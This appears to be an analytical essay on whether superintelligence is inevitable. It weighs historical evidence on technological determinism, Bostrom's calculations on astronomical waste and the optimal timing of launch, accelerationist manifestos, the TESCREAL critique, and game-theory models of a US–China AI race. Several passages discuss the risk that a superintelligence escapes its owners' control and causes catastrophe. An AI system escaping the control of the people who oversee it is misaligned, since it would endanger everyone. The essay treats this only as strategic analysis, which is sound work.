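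Mechanize is a company that aims to automate the economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The founders benefit if talented readers decide that holding back is pointless. This is a good reason to check their evidence, but not to assume it is wrong. Their critics have interests too. Drago, who answers the founders at length in *Technocalvinism* (2025), co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up that aims to give each person an AI model working on their behalf. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago thinks the founders have a similar belief about technology, which conveniently leaves nobody to blame for building it.

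### One inventor fewer

Simultaneous invention is real, and it shows that most inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But simultaneous invention shows much less about what happens when something affects every inventor at once.

As an invented example, suppose twenty teams are working on a problem, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. If one team gives up, the chance is still about 99 per cent. But if a law or a loss of funding cuts every team's chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. An engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize is like the team that gives up, while a treaty would be more like the law that lowers every team's chance.

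Lists of simultaneous inventions are also subject to selection bias. They include only things that people did invent, since an idea nobody pursued leaves no patent filings to compare. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Gilman describes a related effect of hindsight, in which the future looks wide open now, but a later historian who knows the outcome will explain that the events of 2026 more or less had to happen.

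The claim that inventions follow quickly once their parts exist also has exceptions. Fortier-Dubois, who has charted more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, was surprised by how late the hourglass appeared. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and glassblowing began in the Middle East about 2,000 years ago. The earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built mechanical clocks. People seem to have had what they needed to make one for some 1,300 years before then.

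### Dependencies do not make a timetable

Fortier-Dubois still thinks that technologies form something like a tree, as he explains in Asterisk. Strictly, it is a directed acyclic graph, with arrows that run from earlier inventions to later ones and never loop back. For example, nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses.

But such a graph fixes the order of two inventions only when a chain of arrows connects them. Suppose one line of research has five inventions that must come in sequence, and a separate line has another five. Without these dependencies, the ten inventions could come in 3,628,800 different orders. With them, 252 orders are still possible, because people can finish either line first or switch between the two at any point.

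The order matters if one line of work makes machines more powerful and the other makes them safer. Drago's example is computer security, where he sees no reason why tools for attack must come before tools for defence. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," he writes. Deliberately changing the order is called differential technological development, and Bostrom was an early advocate of it. His view is compatible with the completion conjecture, which is about which capabilities people end up with, not the order in which they get them.

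Real lines of AI research are harder to separate than those in this example. Work on making models follow instructions, for instance, can make them both safer and more useful. How much freedom people have over the order therefore depends on the particular technologies, and cannot be determined just from the fact that inventions have prerequisites.

### Wheels, llamas and lost concrete

Convergence between isolated societies is good evidence that some inventions are likely to be made, but only over thousands of years. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica. A gap that long is compatible with the founders' claim that societies reach similar technologies, but if "inevitable" allows for such long delays, the word doesn't help anybody decide about AI.

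Drago's favourite counterexample is the wheel, which the founders list among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals suitable for pulling carts. Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts themselves. He adds that llamas can pull carts, yet the Incas used them as pack animals.

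The wheeled toys are the best part of this argument. They show that people can understand a device and not put it to its most obvious use for centuries, which Bostrom allows for when he separates having a capability from using it. The llamas add little, because the Incas who kept them lived in the Andes, far from the Mesoamericans who made the toys. There is also no sign that an Aztec ruler considered carts and rejected them. Perhaps nobody thought of carts, or porters were good enough.

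Drago also cites an astronomical calculating machine that Greeks built in the second century BC, which had no equal in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Another example is Roman concrete, which Drago thinks is the most resilient ever made, and whose recipe was lost for nearly two millennia. These cases are evidence against steady technological progress, but poor evidence that people can choose its direction, because the Romans did not decide to give up the recipe.

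A delay counts as evidence of control only if people could have developed the technology, had some idea of what they would gain, and decided against it for reasons other than cost or difficulty. Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need much more analysis. Gietelink Oldenziel raised the concern that some of the delays on lists like this one may have had technical causes rather than cultural or political ones.

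A believer in a fixed order might dismiss ancient examples on the grounds that those societies were not properly technological. Maas takes up this objection in a 2026 series on contingency in the history of technology. The title of one instalment, *No True Scotland*, alludes to the fallacy of protecting a generalisation by declaring that exceptions do not really count. If people define a civilisation as a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to report that all civilisations develop them. Several items on the founders' list of Aztec and Spanish similarities come close to this circularity.

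The definition also leaves out a great deal. Silbury Hill in England is about as old and as large as the pyramids of Giza, and Neolithic farmers built it without a state like Egypt's. One archaeologist estimated that it took at least as large a share of their resources as the space programme took of America's in the 1970s. The loss of some structures also distorts the record. In the second century AD, the Kushan Empire built wooden towers hundreds of feet high in what is now Peshawar, but fires caused by lightning eventually destroyed them completely.

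The harder objection is that the Industrial Revolution changed everything. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism acts as a "force field" that guides technical change, which makes the path of technology much easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. Maas replies that the break was less sharp than people suppose, and that historians still disagree about whether coal, printing, population or culture was decisive. Without an agreed cause, nobody can say which earlier inventions were dead ends.

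This means no one can exclude ancient cases by definition, but they are still weak evidence of what companies with billions of dollars will do, and Maas accepts that recent societies are probably a better guide. Heilbroner's point also gives the critics some support, because if a particular economic system makes technical change predictable, the predictability depends on that system, and people can change its rules.

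The essay *Are technologies inevitable* takes a reasonable middle position. It begins with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's question of whether evolution would turn out the same if it were rerun. Technology might turn out very differently, because inventors have explored only some of the vast number of possible combinations of existing ideas, and a design that gets ahead by luck tends to attract further investment. On the other hand, the useful combinations may be few, and many routes lead to the same laws of nature. The essay concludes that policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear sooner or later.

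### Technologies without a substitute

The founders could concede almost all of this and still rely on their claim about substitutes. Their case requires only one technology to be irresistible, and does not depend on when the Aztecs might have invented the wheelbarrow.

Besides nuclear weapons, their evidence consists of failed restrictions. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but the controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In each case a government was trying to contain something that people already had. These examples give serious reason to doubt that anyone could control superintelligence once it exists and others can copy it,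 but they are weaker evidence about whether people could refrain from building it in the first place.

Human cloning is closer to that situation, and the founders admit that it looks like a real counterexample. They answer that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that a single generation without it proves little.

Drago complains that this kind of reply makes the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology developed despite opposition had decisive advantages and that the advantages of an abandoned one were too small. He is right about the danger, but the theory can be tested. Researchers could ask independent judges to rate the expected advantages of technologies proposed in the past, without telling them what happened next, and then check whether societies ever gave up the highly rated ones. Neither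 the founders nor their critics have done this.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for wind and solar power anyway, production grew, and costs fell until renewables could compete. Unlike the loss of the concrete, this was a deliberate choice of a different technology, and it changed what was available to everyone else.

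Whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on earlier decisions. Solar power, for example, was not a good substitute until people made it one. The founders could say that they expect choice to be possible in energy because it has substitutes, but they cannot treat whether AI has a substitute as fixed.

The argument then depends on whether anyone can make a good substitute for machines that replace people entirely. Drago proposes AI that assists workers, models that individuals control, and very capable systems confined to one field, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Part of his case was that AI agents in 2025 were too unreliable to replace workers, which is less convincing now that agents finish many research tasks unaided. Narrow systems look more promising as a substitute for superintelligence. If they could supply most of the medicines and materials that people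 want from superintelligence, it should be possible to restrain general systems under the founders' own rule. Drago admits he cannot guarantee that his approach will work.

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* identifies a different gap in the argument. The founders infer from past failures that humanity cannot steer, but humanity may get better at acting together. Kulveit thinks the long-run trend points that way, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could find its own way through the tree. This is more a hope than a finding, but the founders do assume that machines will improve and institutions will not.

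### Determinists who draw the opposite moral

Some of the most interesting replies come from people who accept much of the determinism. *Human agency at stake*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by senyakk, disputes a colleague's argument that a few people at a few decisive moments have an outsized effect on history. The colleague, Ilija Lichkovski, used as his main example Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

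Petrov's decision may have saved civilisation, but it does not show that anyone can choose between inventions. It bears on the completion conjecture because the conjecture is conditional on research continuing, and a nuclear war could have ended research. Lichkovski's other main example was movable type. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far greater effects in Europe, where printers needed only a small alphabet. Senyakk replies that everyone adopted movable type in the end, and that digital type now handles Chinese characters with ease. In this view, adoption could have taken more or less time, but it would have happened eventually.

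Senyakk therefore agrees with Mechanize that full automation is coming unless a catastrophe destroys civilisation or throws it back to the Stone Age. But who owns the machines and who benefits from them is still undecided. Senyakk thinks the real choice is whether humanity takes "full material ownership and control" of its technology, and that speeding up automation does not settle this.

Keller is also more of a technological determinist than most, and is alarmed for a related reason. Governments that get their income from oil or minerals often treat citizens badly because they do not depend on citizens' work. If AI does all the work, every government could be in that position. Keller does not want to halt AI, and takes into account the lives that would be lost if progress slowed, but thinks anyone who speeds up AI is responsible for leaving society less time to prepare.

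In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The founders expect most people to live well anyway, from investments, charity and government payments. The government payments would depend on tax laws, which the order of inventions does not determine.

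## The argument that humanity has a duty to build it

Many people who expect superintelligence also think humanity ought to build it. They usually reason that advanced technology could support an enormous number of good lives, that the lives of people who don't exist yet matter, and that every delay loses some of those lives forever. If people ought to prevent great losses when they can, then they have a duty to bring this future about.

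### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to put a number on the loss. He began with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. A civilisation with very advanced nanotechnology might get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each star. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷, so the number of simulated people who could be alive at once is

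10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. On that assumption, delay loses more than ten trillion (10¹³) potential lives per second.

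Bostrom concluded from these figures that safety matters more than speed, because extinction would lose all of those lives and delay loses only some. His advice to utilitarians was "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources stay usable for one billion, waiting ten million years wastes 1 per cent of them, which is the same expected loss as a 1 per cent chance of never reaching them. Bostrom therefore judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth more than ten million years of delay.

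On the same assumptions, arriving a year sooner would justify only about a one-in-a-billion increase in extinction risk. Anyone who quotes the 10²⁹ figure as a reason to race leaves out this part of the paper's argument.

The paper does not show that going slowly is safest. Someone could argue that building superintelligence soon would lower the total risk, because it would protect people from engineered pandemics and nuclear war. That argument would depend on estimates of those dangers and of the danger from AI itself, not on the number of stars.

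### "A form of murder"

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, made a much blunter case for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so he thinks any slowing of AI "will cost lives". He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them was prevented from existing. He also dismisses "existential risk", which was decisive for Bostrom, by listing it among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology.

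Andreessen is right that if AI would produce cures sooner, slowing it down would cause preventable deaths. But his use of the word "murder" for this is too broad. By the same standard, an investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine would be a murderer, and so would almost everyone else with money to spare.

The manifesto also leaves out any deaths that AI might cause. Fortune (2023) made this objection and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, which would probably slow some medical research too.

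### Taking orders from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, tries to derive the duty to build superintelligence from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of it. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures ever more usable energy, and they regard evolution, intelligence and capitalism as examples of this tendency. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up, and has no particular loyalty to biological life.

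Even if the physics extends to stock markets, which is far from certain, the existence of a tendency is not a reason to help it along. A reader commenting on the original post illustrated this with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the ecosystem.

Thermodynamics also determines which way a process tends to go, but not how fast. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. A law that delayed superintelligence by a century would not conflict with any physical principle.

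Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument that does not depend on the physics. They think society is too complex for regulators to model, so it adapts best when many people try many different things. They cite Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it. This is a reasonable case for letting companies experiment. But a population can adapt after a failure only if some of its members survive, so the argument fails if one bad experiment could kill everybody.

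### "Will" and "must"

Whether people will build superintelligence depends on technical difficulty, money and what they decide. That doesn't settle whether they have a duty to build it, which depends on whose lives count and how much risk is acceptable. The ice caps are melting, for example, but no one has a duty to help them melt. Nor does a duty to do something make it certain to happen. People may have a duty to end extreme poverty and still not end it.

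Andreessen conflates inevitability with duty when he defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward "to ensure the fulfillment" of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. A law of nature, such as gravity, holds whether or not anyone acts to fulfill it. Later he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that people are responsible for it, a view that suits a call to action much better.

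A person could consistently believe that superintelligence will arrive sooner or later and that humanity has a duty to build it, if they also believe that people control the date and that an earlier date saves lives. But this is only the weaker kind of inevitability, which allows for delay.

### Surgery for eight billion patients

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the careful argument for speed that the manifesto lacks. He considers only what would be best for people already alive, not future generations. He had noted briefly in a 2003 paper that this restriction favours speed, because people alive now benefit only if they survive until superintelligence arrives. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery on a patient who will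 otherwise die.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

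The 97 per cent figure describes an average and is not a recommendation. A 96 per cent chance that everybody dies this year would pass the test, because 4 per cent of 1,400 years is 56 years. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, and his later models give less weight to the later years of a very long life.

He then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk each year while people continue to die. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

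(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table applies this formula to four speeds of safety research.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when research is neither very slow nor very fast. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

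The results depend heavily on the death rate. A constant 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average lifespan, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people who will die in the next 40 years will die late in that period. The lower rate is the relevant one for a short delay. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, using the lower rate reduces the launch threshold from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. For a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait then grows from eight months to roughly a decade.

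In Bostrom's fuller models, caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence favours speed. He also thinks safety research will go fastest just after capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build capable systems quickly and then be ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

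He says none of this implies a particular policy. A badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into the military, or let cheaper hardware pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that factors outside the paper would matter to an overall judgement.

The largest of those factors is whether future generations count. In the 2003 paper, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justified a delay of more than ten million years. In the simple 2026 model, when the risk is already low, the same cut justifies a delay of about five months, or about a year and a half at today's death rate. Almost all of the gap arises because the 2003 calculation includes people who might never exist and the 2026 model leaves them out.

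The statistician Olle Häggström, who once praised Bostrom's book on superintelligence, reads the new paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain than most people from developing superintelligence quickly.

### Shared premises and a eugenic past

Other critics ask where the supposed duty came from. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. The *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, spells it out as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmism is close to Extropianism. Rationalists are a community that tries to reason better, and effective altruists try to do as much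 good as possible with limited resources. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about Gebru and Torres's paper, mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now".

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain common among people building AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They add that companies use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

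Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But an idea's history alone does not refute it. Modern statistics owes a great deal to Fisher, who was also a eugenicist. The critics therefore have to show that current arguments still rank people as eugenicists did. They can find something like that ranking in Andreessen's manifesto, which says that smart people and societies do better on virtually every measure and has a section called "Becoming Technological Supermen". It is harder to find in *Astronomical Waste*, which counts every worthwhile life equally, however clever the person is.

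Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. In a passage republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can properly test a system only if someone has defined its uses, so they recommend building AI for specific tasks. This resembles Drago's proposal for narrow systems. If this approach worked, the duty to save lives would not require building superintelligence.

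In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objects that the label groups together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people. Brennan accepts that they share assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. American Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all.

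Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the paper, gives a similar warning and adds that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) argues that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins and reports that Andreessen's Twitter profile once described him as a "TESCREAList".

The label helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think AI matters more than almost anything else, but it does not predict what either wants done about it. They disagree about whether humanity has a duty to build superintelligence.

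### Becker's doubts and Ćirković's reply

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a background in physics, challenges the imagined future itself in *More Everything Forever* (2025), doubting that people will ever live permanently in space or build superintelligent AI. He considers humanity's greatest problems to be "social problems, requiring social solutions". He argues that even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, people would have a better chance of surviving on Earth than in the Mars base Elon Musk wants, where everyone would die without supplies.

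If Becker is right about space, there are no 10²⁹ lives per second to lose. A defender could answer that he might be wrong, and that even a one-in-a-million chance of settling the supercluster leaves an expected loss of 10²³ lives per second. But an argument that survives almost any amount of doubt is suspicious for that reason. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after cases in which a tiny chance of a vast reward seems to justify anything. Brennan says that philosophers in these movements mostly treat it as a paradox to solve. Becker's doubts about AI are harder to defend after the progress of 2026.

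*The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) is a hostile review of Becker's book from the transhumanist side. Milan Ćirković is a Belgrade astronomer who co-edited a volume on global catastrophes with Bostrom, and *Astronomical Waste* cites his even larger estimate of the lives lost through delay. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it.

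The contradiction exists only if the regulation's sole purpose is to prevent superintelligence. Alchemists never made gold, but a town could still sensibly stop them from filling the streets with mercury fumes. A company trying to build an impossible machine can likewise waste money and harm people.

Ćirković also rejects Becker's distinction between technical and social problems. He follows the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who defined technology as the "active human interface with the material world", and counts social solutions as technology. Under a definition this broad, a new voting system or a better-run hospital might qualify as technological progress, so a duty to pursue technology would not be a duty to build superintelligence in particular. Becker admits that he doesn't know what should replace the dream of an immortal future in space. Ćirković treats this as a confession of bankruptcy,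 but a critic can show that a duty lacks support without having an alternative.

Ćirković agrees with the critics about inevitability. He writes that no outcome will follow "with a metaphysical necessity" and that human decisions, perhaps along with some chance, will determine which future comes about.

### Whether the duty could bind people who never agreed to it

Ćirković complains that future people "have no voice" when critics try to preserve humanity as it is, but nobody has asked most living people about superintelligence either.

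Some duties to future people clearly do not depend on anyone's consent. A factory owner may not bury leaking drums of poison that will sicken a town in a hundred years, even if every living resident votes for it. Brennan makes a similar point about climate change, which will do much of its harm to people not yet born.

But the poison harms people who will exist anyway. *Astronomical Waste* relies on a duty to bring people into existence, and if they never exist, the failure has wronged nobody. Many people accept strong duties to their descendants but reject a duty to have as many descendants as possible, so a public that rejects that second duty is not simply being selfish.

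Even if humanity has a duty to build superintelligence, it does not follow that a company may carry out that duty at other people's risk. A person's duty to give to charity does not entitle a neighbour to take the money from their account and donate it. Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises the same difficulty, because surgeons normally need the patient's agreement. Building superintelligence would expose all eight billion people to the risk at once, and some of the people building it have a financial stake in going ahead.

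Bostrom's own models make it hard for a defender to claim that sensible people would agree if they understood the odds. Their answers would differ because the best launch date shifts by years depending on how fast safety research moves and how much a person values a very long life. Bostrom also says the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

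Requiring everyone's consent to build superintelligence would not work, because the resulting ban would also impose a choice on people who disagreed with it. Someone with a terminal illness might accept a 20 per cent risk, and a ban would deny them that choice. People therefore need some way to decide together. Voters can lift a ban that turns out to be a mistake, though too late for those who died waiting, whereas nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

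## The argument that rivals will build it anyway

Some people who think superintelligence is dangerous work on it anyway because they expect a rival to continue if they stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes one believer: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The rival may be another company, but in American debates it is usually China.

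The strongest argument for inevitability is that each government and company, choosing sensibly on its own, will choose to build superintelligence. Their choices are real under this argument, which also doesn't depend on a trend continuing or on inventions coming in a fixed order.

### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism explains why such choices might matter little in the long run. Even if countries are free to refuse a technology that would make them much richer or better armed, those that adopt it will tend to conquer, outgrow or intimidate those that don't, and others will copy the winners to avoid the same fate. Eventually nearly every surviving country has the technology, including many whose people never wanted it.

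The theory leaves room for choice, because competitive pressure can take a long time to arrive. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years. Historians disagree about how strict the policy was, but Japan could sustain it while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853 with a demand for trade, and within fifty years Japan had a modern army and navy. The shogun had real control over how many guns Japan made in any one decade of the 1700s, but foreign competition mattered more over four centuries. Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales.

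AI developers can't count on 250 years of isolation. Companies in the United States and China follow each other's work closely, and a machine that outperformed people at everything would give whoever controlled it an enormous advantage.

However, competition favours technologies that make their owners stronger, and a superintelligence that escaped its owners' control would leave them weaker or dead. So although adaptationism explains why countries end up with guns and railways, it gives no reason to expect them to build a machine that nobody can control, except by mistake.

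### A race between two countries

Over years rather than centuries, much depends on what each country expects the other to do. Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. The table gives invented scores for the results, where higher is better. The scores in the last column include a 10 per cent chance of disaster whenever either country races. A disaster takes 20 points from each country, so the risk lowers each country's score by an average of 2 points, even if that country held back.

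| | No shared danger | 10% chance of a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | racer 4, other 0 | racer 2, other −2 |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

Without the danger, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people usually have in mind when they say that nobody can stop.

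The danger makes holding back the best reply to a rival that holds back, because it scores 3 and racing now scores only 2. If the rival races, racing is still better, at −1 instead of −2. The game now has two stable outcomes, both countries holding back or both racing, because in either case neither country can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

What a country should do now depends on whether it expects its rival to hold back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2p − (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so a government that thinks its rival will probably hold back should hold back too. A government that thinks the race is inevitable sets p at zero, so it races. If both governments believe this, each ends up with −1 when it could have had 3, and the outcome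 will seem to confirm their belief.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a real race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, because it would risk war, loss of control over the machine and the collapse of a country's own political system. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for the American think tank RAND, Root concludes more tentatively that adding existential and other cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

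### When holding back pays

Many disagreements about whether the race is inevitable are really about how likely and how bad a disaster would be. With the scores above, racing alone gains 1 point over mutual restraint, and a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 points cancels that gain. Below 5 per cent the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so two governments that both put the risk at 1 per cent will race however much they trust each other. If they think the disaster would cost 200 points, the threshold drops to half a per cent.

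The result also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the table, the risk is 10 per cent whether one country races or both do. Suppose instead that each country's project has its own separate 10 per cent chance of causing disaster. If both race, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, which lowers each country's average score by 3.8 points, to −2.8. A country that holds back while its rival races gets −2. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, so even a government certain that its rival will race should hold back.

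*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses a similar game, in which two players decide whether to press a button that sets off self-improving AI. A number r measures the risk. If each press adds to the risk, an r of 3/4 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while an r of 3/2 makes pressing the button a bad idea even for a selfish player. If a second press adds no risk, an r of 3/2 produces a game with no dominant strategy, in which each player's best move depends on what the other does.

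Nobody knows which assumption fits superintelligence. A second project adds little danger if methods of controlling AI fail for a reason common to every project, but a lot if disasters depend on how careful each team is. Competition from a second project probably also makes the first less careful.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they vary the size of the leading country's advantage, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be and how much uncertainty there is about what superintelligence requires. Both countries race when they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. Between these cases, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the country behind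 takes the opportunity to race.

That last possibility is bad news for anyone who wants the leading country to stop by itself. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a moratorium "currently appear limited", though they think rising fear of AI is widening them. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but the model's results do not always support that campaign.

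In the model, countries also have more reason to race when they are sure what building superintelligence would take, and more reason to pause when they doubt that anyone can win. The AI progress of 2026 may therefore have had mixed effects by making both the danger and the prize more believable. Telling governments that superintelligence is certain probably encourages them to race, even if the speaker means it as a warning.

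All these games have two players, but the real race has more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working on AGI. If each had a 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all 72 would do so would be 0.99⁷², or about 49 per cent. With five projects it would be 95 per cent. Five is the more realistic number while the most capable models still need so much computing power.

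### Racing to stay ahead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a safety argument for racing. He argued that a country with a long lead could slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to make its AI safe. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan requires China to watch the United States pull ahead without attacking, which is a lot to expect of a nuclear power that fears permanent defeat. The plan also requires the American government to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of that in an administration that has promised "global AI dominance" and shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people intend. If the race is close, the United States may not have a lead to use.

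Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing is self-defeating. Racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would let the winner overpower every other military, but a machine that powerful would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. It would probably arrive suddenly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to spy, copy or intervene. A sudden arrival would leave hardly any time to learn how to control it. Even if people did control it, the few in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would be a poor result for anyone who raced to protect democracy.

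They do admit that a country could rationally race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Building is then the smaller risk. This is probably how many careful people justify working on superintelligence.

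The calculation's weak point is that it treats the 20 per cent as a fixed fact about China, when China's decision depends partly on what it thinks the United States is doing. If an American halt with inspections brought the figure below 10 per cent, holding back would become the smaller risk.

### Checking on a rival

Even if two countries would both prefer to hold back, each needs to know that the other is doing so. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

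*The Manhattan Trap* draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why inspections are difficult. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its word, but what they see may also help its enemies. The problem is smaller when military versions of a technology are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and when armies and businesses don't already use it widely, but AI in general does badly on both counts.

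Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to police, because a project to build it should look different from most civilian AI work and because no economy can depend on it before it exists. They suggest keeping the data centres that train the largest models separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without learning about the military systems.

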